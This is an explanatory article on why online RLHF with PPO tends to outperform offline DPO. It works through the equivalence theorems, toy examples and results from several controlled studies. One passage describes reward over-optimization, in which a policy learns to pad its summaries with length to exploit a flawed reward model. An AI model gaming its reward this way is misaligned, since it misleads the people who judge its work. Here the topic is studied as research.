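# Why reinforcement learning beats offline fine-tuning on human preferences: the competing explanations

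## What are the offline and online routes from preferences to a trained model?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model. It comes after pretraining, which teaches the model to continue text from a very large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate example answers. In preference fine-tuning, a person, or another model used in place of a person, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and developers use many such comparisons to adjust the model. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that SFT pushes a model token by token towards one particular text, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows which ones to avoid.

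Developers can use the comparisons in two ways. In offline preference fine-tuning, they train the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, most often with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). In online preference fine-tuning, they usually first train a separate reward model to predict the human judgments, then have the language model write new responses and train it on the scores the reward model gives them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic form of online preference fine-tuning. Both routes can start from the same human data, and under ideal assumptions they should produce the same model. In practice the online route usually produces a better model, and researchers disagree about why. The proposed explanations are gaps in the data, the value of exploration, better generalization by reward models, models too limited to represent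 the truth, and the possibility that checking an answer is easier than writing one.

### One post and two summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, a task that later comparisons of the two routes often reuse. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first date, which is the next day. He met the girl at a festival a few days earlier, and they will cycle half an hour to the beach.

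A supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters wrote one summary of this post, *a*, and the man who posted it wrote another, *b*. Summary *a* mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, while *b* mentions a first date after three years in a relationship. Both include much the same question about what to bring and do. If a labeler picks *a*, perhaps because *b* makes it sound as if he had just come out of a long relationship, the dataset gains one record containing the post *x*, the winner *a* and the loser *b*. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of this kind, using summaries by several models and by the original posters.

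Both routes begin with the SFT model. A language model assigns a probability to every response by multiplying the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers call the model a policy, written π(y|x) for a response *y* to a prompt *x*. Training changes one copy of the SFT model. A second copy, the reference policy π_ref, stays frozen so that researchers can measure how far the first has moved from it.

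A verdict such as "*a* is better" has to become something that a model can fit. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden quality score *r* and that the chance of one response winning depends on the difference in scores:

```
P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))
```

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If *a* has a score of 1.2 and *b* a score of 0.4, labelers should pick *a* about 69% of the time. Adding the same amount to the scores of all summaries of a post doesn't change these probabilities. The model is a simplification, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that it becomes unreasonable when a dataset pools the verdicts of different raters. But DPO and the standard reward model both assume it, so this assumption alone doesn't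 distinguish the two routes.

### The online route: a reward model, then PPO

An explicit reward model is a network that reads a prompt with a complete response and returns one number. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the SFT model by adding a new output layer that produces a single score. For the beach post, training minimizes

```
loss = −log σ(r(a) − r(b))
```

which is small when the network scores *a* well above *b* and large when it has them the wrong way round. After many comparisons the network can score any summary of any post, including summaries that no labeler has read. For instance, the same researchers' model after feedback training wrote a third summary, *c*, which mentions the first ever date, the cycling and the mix of nerves and excitement. If *c* was not among the compared summaries, the reward model still gives it a score, which may be right or wrong.

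The next step is to find a policy whose responses score highly but which stays near the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

```
maximize over π:   E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),   with y drawn from π
```

The first term, E[r(x, y)], is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence here is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses that the policy writes. It is zero if the two policies are identical. A summary that the trained policy writes ten times as often as the reference policy counts as log 10, or about 2.3, in the average. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps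 the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

The average is taken over the policy's own responses, so it changes as the policy changes. Text also consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot directly follow a gradient from the score back through the words. Instead they use reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). The current policy writes a batch of summaries (on-policy sampling), and the reward model scores each finished one. Another network, the value function, estimates from a partial summary how much reward will follow. PPO uses the advantage, which is the actual reward minus the reward expected at that point, to determine which tokens to make more likely and which to make less likely.

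PPO also limits the size of each step. It divides each token's new probability by its probability when the policy generated the batch, then clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1 (*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2026). Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the band (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, for example, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 20% more likely than before. This limit applies from one batch to the next and is separate from the KL penalty, which is measured against the fixed starting policy. After the update, the policy generates a new batch. A typical setup uses four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function.

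### The offline route: DPO

DPO leaves out the reward model, the value function and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the KL-regularized objective above, by treating the policy itself as a reward model. The implicit reward of a response is β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]: positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy, negative if less likely. Putting this quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for the beach post:

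```
loss = −log σ( β·log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] − β·log[π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)] )
```

This is the reward model's loss again, with a log-ratio of probabilities where the score used to be.

The gradient of this loss raises the probability of *a* and lowers that of *b*. It is weighted by how wrong the implicit reward is about the pair, so the more the implicit reward favours *b* over *a*, the larger the weight. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and give *a* a 50% chance of winning. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because a version without it can make the model degenerate.

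With β at 0.1, a predicted probability of 69% for *a* requires the two log-ratios to differ by 8, which means that the odds of the policy writing *a* rather than *b* must be about 3,000 times what they are under the reference policy. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so the policy can make *a* more likely or *b* less likely, or even make both less likely as long as *b* falls by a larger factor. Summary *c* does not appear in the formula. Its probability changes only as a side effect, because the same network produces every summary and all the probabilities must add up to one.

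The method as outlined assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses. In practice, people often reuse a public dataset of responses from another model. If the original SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference policy to imitate the preferred responses, which brings it closer to the source of the data.

### Online DPO

Nothing in the DPO loss requires the pairs to be old. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, turn it into an online method with a short loop:

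1. Draw a prompt, such as the beach post.
2. Sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Have a judge choose the better one.
4. Take one gradient step on the DPO loss for this pair, then return to the first step with the updated policy.

The procedure treats the sampled texts and the verdict as fixed, so the gradient passes only through the loss. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the result as the ordinary DPO loss with pairs drawn from the current policy. In Guo and colleagues' version, the judge is a large language model prompted to compare the two responses.

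Swamy and colleagues sample new responses once per round of training instead of at every gradient step, and they use a different judge, a reward model trained on the original comparisons. They sample 25 responses to each prompt, rank them with the reward model, and keep the top and bottom responses as a new pair. Then they run DPO on the new pairs, with the policy that generated them as the reference. The data become slightly stale as the policy changes during the round.

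Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model in a similar way but doesn't train the policy. The policy generates N responses, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This is an easy way to see how much a reward model can add to a given policy. The selected responses follow a different distribution from the policy's own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence between the two as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 2.3 for N = 25.

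### Three changes under one word

A developer who replaces offline DPO with PPO changes three things at once. A separate reward model comes in, the training responses now come from the current policy, and a different optimizer does the updating. If the new model is better, any of the three could be responsible, or some combination. The procedures in the literature bundle the changes differently:

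| Procedure | Separate judge | Responses used in training | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO (Rafailov and colleagues) | none | fixed pairs | DPO loss |
| RLHF with PPO (Stiennon and colleagues) | reward model from the human comparisons | fresh, from the current policy | PPO with a value function |
| Online DPO, reward-model labels (Swamy and colleagues) | reward model from the same comparisons as offline DPO | fresh each round | DPO loss |
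| Online DPO, language-model labels (Guo and colleagues) | larger language model with a prompt | fresh at each step | DPO loss |

The optimizer is the easiest of the three to hold constant, though PPO is a poor choice for this. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, point out that PPO is designed to train on the policy's own samples, so it is unclear how to run it offline. They use IPO, a relative of DPO, for both online and offline training, and change only the source of the responses and their labels. IPO's loss is a squared error that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. Swamy and colleagues make the same comparison with DPO. Both studies still change the source of the responses and the source of the labels together, because a fresh response has no label until a judge supplies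 one, and the judge in both is a separate model.

Papers also use "offline" and "online" in different senses. Stiennon and colleagues call their data collection "offline" because they sent comparisons to labelers in large batches, but their policy trained with PPO on its own samples. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), both the offline and online procedures fit a reward model, and "online" means that each round collects new preference data on responses from an updated policy.

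### New labels and imputed labels

That last usage points to a difference that matters more than the names, which is whether people judge new outputs. Suppose the policy writes summary *c* and a labeler compares it with *a*. The labeler's choice adds new evidence about what people want to the dataset. Stiennon and colleagues describe their three steps as a cycle that can be repeated with such fresh comparisons.

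Now suppose that the reward model compares *c* with *a* instead. Swamy and colleagues call the resulting label imputed. It is calculated from the old comparisons, and by the data-processing inequality from information theory, processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source. Even a million imputed labels therefore add no information about human preferences beyond what was in the original comparisons. They may still help training make better use of that information, and much of the dispute is about whether and how they do.

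The argument holds only if the reward model had no other source of information. A reward model trained on a second, broader dataset brings in outside information. So does the annotator in Guo and colleagues' setup, which is a much larger model than the policy it supervises. A gain over offline DPO in that setup could come from the fresh samples or from the stronger annotator.

Imputed labels can also be systematically wrong. If labelers picked the longer summary slightly more often than its content deserved, the reward model may reward length itself. A policy trained against it will then write longer and longer summaries, at first covering the post better and later adding padding. Researchers call this over-optimization and consider it a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)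 defines it as the regime in which more of the learned reward means strictly less of the true one. The KL penalty is meant to limit it. Over-optimization can also occur without a reward model, because a fixed set of comparisons is still an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the concept to DPO and its relatives.

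Detecting over-optimization requires a measure of quality that the policy did not train on. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to a rival's or to a fixed baseline. Human judges are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replace them with a large "gold" reward model. It labels the comparisons, a smaller proxy reward model trains on those labels, and the gold model later scores the policy's responses. Tang and colleagues adapt this design, using a golden preference model that compares two responses side by side. In such experiments the true judge is known exactly and costs little to use, but the setup loses some realism. Tang and colleagues warn that the controlled setting may distort how hard the reward is to learn.

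## Why should the two routes give the same answer?

Offline and online training have the same objective, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For any fixed reward function, this objective has an exact closed-form solution. The argument that both routes should reach the same policy rests on this solution, and Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from it.

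### The optimal policy

For a prompt *x* and a reward function *r*, the optimal policy is

```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)
```

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. The products don't usually add up to one, so the formula divides them by their sum Z(x), the partition function. The smaller β is, the further the rewards can move the policy from the reference.

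A short calculation shows why no other policy does better. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x). Putting this expression for the reward into the objective gives

```
E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)  =  β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*)
```

The first term on the right is the same for every policy π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy.

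Suppose a prompt asks for the colour of a front door, and the only possible responses are red, green and blue. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, and β is 1. The rewards are 0 for red, ln 2 (about 0.69) for green and ln 3 (about 1.10) for blue, so their exponentials are 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which add up to 2. Dividing by 2 gives the optimal probabilities: 1/6 for red, 1/3 for green and 1/2 for blue.

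Two other policies show what the optimum balances:

| Policy (red, green, blue) | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.597 | 0 | 0.597 |
| Always blue (0, 0, 1) | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |
| Optimal (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | 0.780 | 0.087 | 0.693 |

Always answering blue earns the most reward, but the KL penalty cancels all of it.

### How DPO inverts the formula

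Nobody can use the formula directly on a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Swamy and colleagues limited summaries to 53 tokens in their experiments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^249 possible sequences of that length. PPO avoids the sum by sampling responses and improving the policy step by step.

DPO avoids it by running the formula backwards. The rearranged version above expresses the reward through the optimal policy, apart from the unknown β·log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same β·log Z(x), so the unknown term cancels:

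```
P(green preferred to red) = σ( β·log[π*(green)/π_ref(green)] − β·log[π*(red)/π_ref(red)] )
```

Developers can therefore use this formula to train a policy to predict the labelers' choices, and the loss for this training is the DPO loss. If the policy predicts the choices perfectly, it is also the optimal policy for the reward that explains them.

In the door example, the rewards imply that labelers pick green over red 2/3 of the time, blue over red 3/4 of the time and blue over green 3/5 of the time. Suppose developers collect so many comparisons that the observed shares match these numbers exactly.

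The online route starts by fitting a reward model. A share of 2/3 means odds of 2 to 1, so the model must score green ln 2 above red. Odds of 3 to 1 put blue ln 3 above red. The comparisons don't fix the overall level of the scores, so the model might return 5, 5.69 and 6.10 for red, green and blue instead of 0, 0.69 and 1.10. Adding 5 to every reward multiplies all three exponentials and their sum by the same number, so the optimal policy is still 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and reinforcement learning should find it.

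The offline route uses DPO to fit the policy to the same shares. The uniform reference cancels, so green must be twice as probable as red, and blue three times as probable as red. Since the probabilities must add up to one, red gets 1/6, green 1/3 and blue 1/2.

The implicit rewards of this policy, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], are −0.69, 0 and 0.41. Each is lower than the original reward by log Z, which is ln 2 here. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of equivalent rewards includes one that can be written as a log-ratio of this form for some policy. A policy can therefore represent every pattern of Bradley-Terry preferences that a reward model can, provided that the policy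 can be any probability distribution.

### What the equivalence theorems assume

Real datasets are small, noisy and incomplete, and real networks can't represent every distribution. Swamy and colleagues prove two theorems that account for the limits of the data. They compare a policy fitted directly to the preference data with one trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to the same data.

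Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy. In its place, the objective rewards entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability, which has the same effect as a uniform reference. The theorem needs two main assumptions:

- Both routes optimize exactly. The reward model and the directly trained policy reach the best possible fit, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward.
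- The two classes of models express the same rewards. Any policy defines a reward for a response, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The reward models available to the developers must cover exactly the rewards that their policies can define in this way.

Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy now minimize the same loss over the same set of reward functions, so both find the same function. If the directly trained policy is π̂, the learned reward is log π̂. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy proportional to the exponential of that reward, which is π̂ again. In the door example, the reward model returns log 1/6, log 1/3 and log 1/2, and reinforcement learning converts these back into 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

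The second theorem restores the KL penalty towards a reference policy and applies to DPO itself. It keeps both assumptions and adds a third, realizability, which here means that the network can represent both the policy that minimizes the DPO loss among all possible policies and the one that does so when the reference is left out. This assumption is necessary because the first policy is the second multiplied by the reference policy and rescaled, and a network that can represent two distributions separately can't always represent their product.

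Neither theorem requires a large dataset or human choices that truly follow the Bradley-Terry model, since both routes use that model. The theorems also don't require comparisons of every response. If labelers in the door example never see blue, every policy that makes green twice as probable as red fits equally well, including (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) and (1/30, 1/15, 9/10). The online route has the same ambiguity, because the reward model can give blue any score, and each score leads to one of these policies. In a revised version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues therefore state the result for whole sets of optimal policies. Both routes have the same set, but two training runs may still end at different policies within it, so explanations based on coverage remain possible.

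The assumption that the policy and reward classes are equal is harder to check. Swamy and colleagues build the policy and the reward model from the same SFT checkpoint, which they consider relatively faithful to the theoretical setting. But networks of equal size don't necessarily express the same functions. A policy computes its reward token by token, each time from only the text so far, while the reward model scores the complete text once.

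Exact optimization is unrealistic. Swamy and colleagues reply in the revised version that optimization is equally imperfect on both routes in their experiments, so it is unlikely to explain a difference in results. This is plausible because they use the same loss and settings throughout, but the training data differ, and one dataset may be easier to fit than another.

### Two projections

Swamy and colleagues also describe the theorems geometrically, as projections. A projection finds the point in a set that is closest to a given point outside it. Here the points are probability distributions, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. The divergence is an average taken over one of the two distributions, and averaging over the other generally gives a different value.

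A forward KL projection averages over the data. If labelers pick green over red 2/3 of the time, a model that predicts 1/2 has a divergence of 0.057 from the data, and a model that predicts 2/3 has a divergence of zero. Minimizing this divergence is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the labelers' choices, which is how developers train both reward models and DPO policies.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a reverse KL projection, in which the average is taken over the policy's own responses. This follows from the rewritten objective above. Because log Z(x) does not depend on the policy, the best policy is the one that minimizes KL(π ‖ π*). If the available policies include π*, the projection is π* itself. Otherwise, it is the available policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*).

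Offline training therefore makes one forward projection, from the data to the set of policies. Online training first makes a forward projection from the data to the set of reward models, then a reverse projection from the learned reward to the set of policies. If the two sets express the same rewards, the learned reward already corresponds to an available policy, and the second step recovers that policy exactly. If they don't, the two routes can produce different policies. Which policy is closer to the truth then depends on whether the policy model or the reward model is too limited.

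### The data-processing objection

The theorems describe ideal training. A second argument applies to imperfect networks as well, and it suggests that the detour through a reward model could even do harm. On the online route, everything the policy learns about human preferences during preference training passes through a chain:

```
human preferences → comparisons → reward model → imputed labels → policy
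```

Each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it, so the data-processing inequality applies at every step. The reward model usually holds less information than the comparisons, because training compresses thousands of choices into an imperfect fit. The labels it produces can't recover the lost information. DPO trains directly on the comparisons.

For example, suppose 300 labelers compare green with red, and 200 pick green. The estimated preference for green is 2/3, with a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices and use it to label 100,000 new pairs. If they treated these labels as human choices, the standard error would seem to fall to about 0.15 points. But the new labels only repeat the reward model's estimate. If the 300 labelers happened to like green more than most people do, the new labels would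 overstate the preference for green by just as much.

The policy also gets some information about human preferences from pretraining and SFT, which used text written by people. This doesn't weaken the objection as long as both routes start from the same SFT model.

Swamy and colleagues add that new samples aren't strictly necessary even for the reinforcement learning step. The reward model and the reference policy already determine the optimal policy, so someone with unlimited computing power could calculate it without sampling any responses, as in the door example. Sampling is a practical way to do that calculation.

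They also find that two standard arguments for online learning don't transfer easily to language models. One is that a learner that acts can see its own mistakes and learn to recover from them. A robot that drifts off a path can steer back, but a language model ordinarily can't delete a token it has written. The other is that rewards are simpler than policies, so a learner can search a smaller class of functions. But in practice, developers often use reward models at least as large as the policy.

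Most replies to the objection concern how well training uses the available information, not how much of it there is.

### Does equivalence need a further condition?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the standard derivation of DPO conceals an assumption. They require the optimal RLHF policy to give the winner of every comparison a higher probability than the loser. The KL penalty doesn't guarantee this. For each pair, the formula for the optimal policy implies

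```
log[π*(winner)/π*(loser)] = log[π_ref(winner)/π_ref(loser)] + (r(winner) − r(loser)) / β
```

If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, the reward term may be too small to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues state that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens in the dataset.

Violations of the condition seem to be common. Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1. The reward term averages only 0.20, while the reference policy's log-ratios have a standard deviation of 46.69. Part of this spread probably comes from length, because log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a longer preferred response tends to start with a much lower log-probability than a shorter rejected one.

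The two routes still agree at the exact optimum when the condition is violated. Suppose labelers' preferences in the door example stay the same, but the reference policy gives red a probability of 8/10, and green and blue 1/10 each. The optimal RLHF policy becomes 8/13 for red, 2/13 for green and 3/13 for blue, so red remains the most probable response although labelers like it least. The condition fails for two of the three pairs. DPO fits the same preferences by doubling the odds of green against red, from 1/8 to 1/4, and tripling those of blue against red, from 1/8 to 3/8, which gives the same probabilities as RLHF.

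Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO works whichever response the optimal policy favours. In a later proof they give a formula for DPO's optimum that matches the one for RLHF. Their case for a difference relies on the claim that DPO can always lower its loss by making the winner still more probable, so that its optimum lies at infinity. This is true of a pair that appears in the data with only one verdict, whether or not the pair satisfies the condition. A reward model can likewise keep lowering its loss on such a pair by widening the gap between the two scores without limit, and exact reinforcement learning would then move the policy just as far. Yang and colleagues are therefore comparing DPO trained on one-sided data with RLHF given the true reward, rather than two routes from the same comparisons.

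The two routes could still differ before training reaches the optimum. The weight that DPO gives a pair shrinks as the winner gains on the loser relative to the reference policy. For a winner that starts one standard deviation behind, at −46.69, the weight falls from 0.5 to less than 0.01 before the two responses become equally probable, and training may well stop before that point. Yang and colleagues regard this as a trap, but the optimal RLHF policy can also leave the loser more probable. With an average reward term, it would move this pair only from −46.69 to about −46.5. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF can favour the loser and call this outcome its optimal trade-off.

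Their experiments show that a bad reference policy hurts DPO. They fine-tuned the reference on rejected responses from 20% of the data, then trained on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with a language model as judge, DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 17.2%, while a variant with an added margin in favour of the preferred response reached 27.6%. However, the variant has a different objective from standard RLHF, and the comparison doesn't include PPO or any other online method. The result supports changing the objective when the reference policy is poor, but it can't explain why online training beats offline training on the same objective.

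### Assumptions that can fail

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, finds that the better choice between DPO and RLHF varies with what the models can express, how much data developers have and whether their modelling assumptions are wrong. The rival explanations divide the possible failures more finely:

| Assumption | Explanation if it fails |
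|---|---|
| The comparisons determine the probability of every response the policy might write | Poor coverage |
| No new information about preferences enters during training | Exploration, with new verdicts on new responses |
| Training reaches the exact optimum on both routes | Fresh samples make the optimum easier to reach |
| Both models extend the same comparisons to unseen responses in the same way | Better generalization by reward models |
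| Both classes express the same rewards, and the policy class contains the optimum | Misspecification |
| A good reward model takes as much data to learn as a good policy | Checking is easier than writing |

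## How large is the online advantage in controlled comparisons?

In controlled comparisons, online training usually beats offline training by a modest margin. In one summarization experiment, offline training raises the win rate by more than 20 percentage points, and online training adds about six more. On a broad set of benchmarks, online training raises the average score by less than one point.

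Most of this evidence comes from four studies. Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues use the same loss function for online and offline training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compare DPO with PPO, so the optimizer changes as well. None of the four separates the effect of fresh responses from the effect of the judge that scores them.

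| Study | What differs between the routes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | responses; a separate preference model labels them | comparisons, starting policy, IPO loss, distance from the starting policy |
| Swamy and colleagues | responses; a separate reward model labels them | comparisons, starting checkpoint, DPO loss, hyperparameters, number of policy updates |
| Ivison and colleagues | responses; a separate reward model scores them; PPO replaces DPO | comparisons, starting model, prompts |
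| Xu and colleagues | responses; a reward model or a ground-truth reward scores them; PPO replaces DPO | benchmark tasks |

### Results with the same loss

Tang and colleagues' "golden" preference model, which stands in for human raters, has 11 billion parameters. The policy and the proxy preference model that judges its new responses have 770 million each.

They ran this experiment on four datasets: the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets from the AI company Anthropic, and Chatbot Arena, in which users compare the answers of two chatbots. Before preference training, they fine-tuned the starting policy on both the winning and losing responses from all four datasets. The offline pairs therefore resemble what the policy already writes, which should help offline fine-tuning.

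Online and offline training may change the policy at different speeds, so comparing them after a fixed number of steps can mislead. Tang and colleagues instead compare them at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. They evaluate many checkpoints from each run and plot win rate against KL divergence. The opponent is a strong policy trained online with the golden model as the judge, and the golden model also decides who wins.

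With both online and offline training, the win rate first rises with the KL divergence and then falls, the usual pattern of over-optimization. At equal KL divergence the online policy is generally better, and its peak win rate is higher on all four datasets. The difference between the peaks is larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tang and colleagues call the overall gap statistically significant, but they present it as curves, not as a single number. They also evaluate on 2,048 prompts from the training data, so the result doesn't cover new prompts.

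The online judge is stronger here than it would be in a matched comparison, because the proxy preference model takes both responses as input together. A policy acting as its own judge must score each response separately through its log-probabilities. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes their preference model more expressive, and that a reward model scoring one response at a time would have been a more careful control.

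Swamy and colleagues use such a reward model. They train Pythia models, a family of open language models, on about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then compares each policy's summaries with summaries written by people. These are the resulting win rates in percent, over three training runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
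| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one epoch | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO starting from the SFT model takes as many gradient steps as one epoch (one pass through the data) of offline DPO, and beats it by 6.4 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger. Online DPO starting from the offline DPO model has had a second round of training, so the fair comparison is with two epochs of offline DPO, which it beats by 7.1 points at 1.4 billion parameters. For the larger model, the online round adds 4.5 points to offline DPO, but a second offline epoch might have produced part of that gain.

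In the table, offline DPO alone achieves about four-fifths of the improvement that online DPO from the SFT model does. The smaller model after online training (56.1%) does about as well as the larger one after offline training (54.9%), so in this experiment switching from offline to online training helped about as much as doubling the size of the model. If the Bradley-Terry model described GPT-4o's choices, a gap of six points against a common opponent would mean that the online policy beats the offline one about 56% of the time.

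Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Swamy and colleagues evaluate on 600 prompts, so a win rate near 55% has a standard error of about two points. Testing both policies on the same prompts should make the estimated difference between them somewhat more precise. The six-point gaps appear at both model sizes and are unlikely to be noise, but the 1.4-point gap between the two online versions of the larger model is too small to interpret.

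Online training might also produce summaries that appeal to GPT-4o without being better. To check this, Swamy and colleagues scored policies without GPT-4o, combining how well a policy predicts the human choices with a KL penalty. A round of online DPO improved the offline DPO policy on this score too, so the choice of judge is less likely to explain the whole gap. But the score measures fit to the training objective, and a policy that fits it better may not write better summaries.

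Swamy and colleagues match the number of policy updates but not the distance from the SFT model. When they start from the offline DPO policy, they also use it as the reference, which lets training move further from the SFT model. Tang and colleagues match this distance and still find an online advantage.

Part of the gap in Swamy and colleagues' experiment may also come from how the online method selects its pairs. It uses the best and worst of 25 summaries, which probably differ more in quality than an ordinary pair from the human dataset.

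### Policy size, amount of data and choice of loss

A gap that occurs only in small models would matter little to developers. Tang and colleagues repeated their comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. For each size, they took the 90th percentile of the results across all runs as the best achievable performance, then divided the offline result by the online one. The gap shrank slowly as the policies grew, and they could not tell whether it would eventually close.

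The proxy preference model stayed the same size as the policies grew. The 11-billion-parameter online policy was trained with a proxy about one-fourteenth its size, so a weak proxy may explain part of the narrowing gap between online and offline performance. Tang and colleagues expect a larger proxy to raise peak online performance and widen the gap again. They also used smaller batches and fewer training steps for the larger policies to save computing power, which makes comparisons between sizes less exact.

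Swamy and colleagues' main results cover only a doubling in model size, and the gap hardly changes over that range. When they trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data, online DPO from the SFT model kept a roughly constant lead of 10 to 12 points over offline DPO. This is nearly twice the lead in their main comparison, and they don't explain the difference. So even within one task and one research group, the direction of the effect is more certain than its magnitude.

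Another possibility is that the loss is at fault. DPO and IPO are contrastive, meaning that they depend only on the difference between the winner and the loser. Tang and colleagues tested a simpler loss, which they call Best-of-2. It ignores the losing response and trains the policy to imitate the winner:

```
loss = −log π(winner | x)
```

Both versions train the policy to imitate preferred responses. The offline version takes these from a fixed dataset, while the online version samples two responses from the policy and uses the one the preference model picks. Neither version uses a contrastive loss, so if that loss caused the whole gap between online and offline training, the gap should disappear.

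The online advantage persisted on two of the three datasets for which Tang and colleagues discuss the result. On the third, Chatbot Arena, offline training matched online training and did slightly better at high KL divergence. They suggest that imitating the winning responses may be enough on this dataset. Chatbot Arena was also one of the two datasets with a smaller gap under IPO, and online and offline training performed about equally well on it with a 3-billion-parameter policy.

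The cause of the gap seems to depend on the loss, so an explanation that works for one loss may fail for another. When Tang and colleagues trained offline on shuffled responses saved from an online run, they closed little of the gap with IPO but nearly all of it with Best-of-2.

### DPO and PPO on broader tasks

Summarization is a narrow test, and developers usually want a model that does many things well. Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter supervised model built on Meta's Llama 2. They evaluated it on 11 benchmarks for factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Then they varied four components of preference training: the comparisons, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used during PPO.

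Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of preference data mattered most. They used DPO to train models on 14 preference datasets, and the models' average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The supervised model they started from scored 56.8, so some datasets made it worse. Training on Chatbot Arena data from 2024, for example, lowered its safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best results came from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that rates several aspects of each response separately and averages the ratings. Training on it raised instruction following by 8.6 points and truthfulness by 12.7. Factual knowledge scores stayed within a point of the supervised model's on every dataset.

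For the comparison of algorithms they chose five datasets and limited each to about 61,000 examples. PPO's reward model learned from the same examples as DPO, and its prompts came from the same dataset. The average scores were:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
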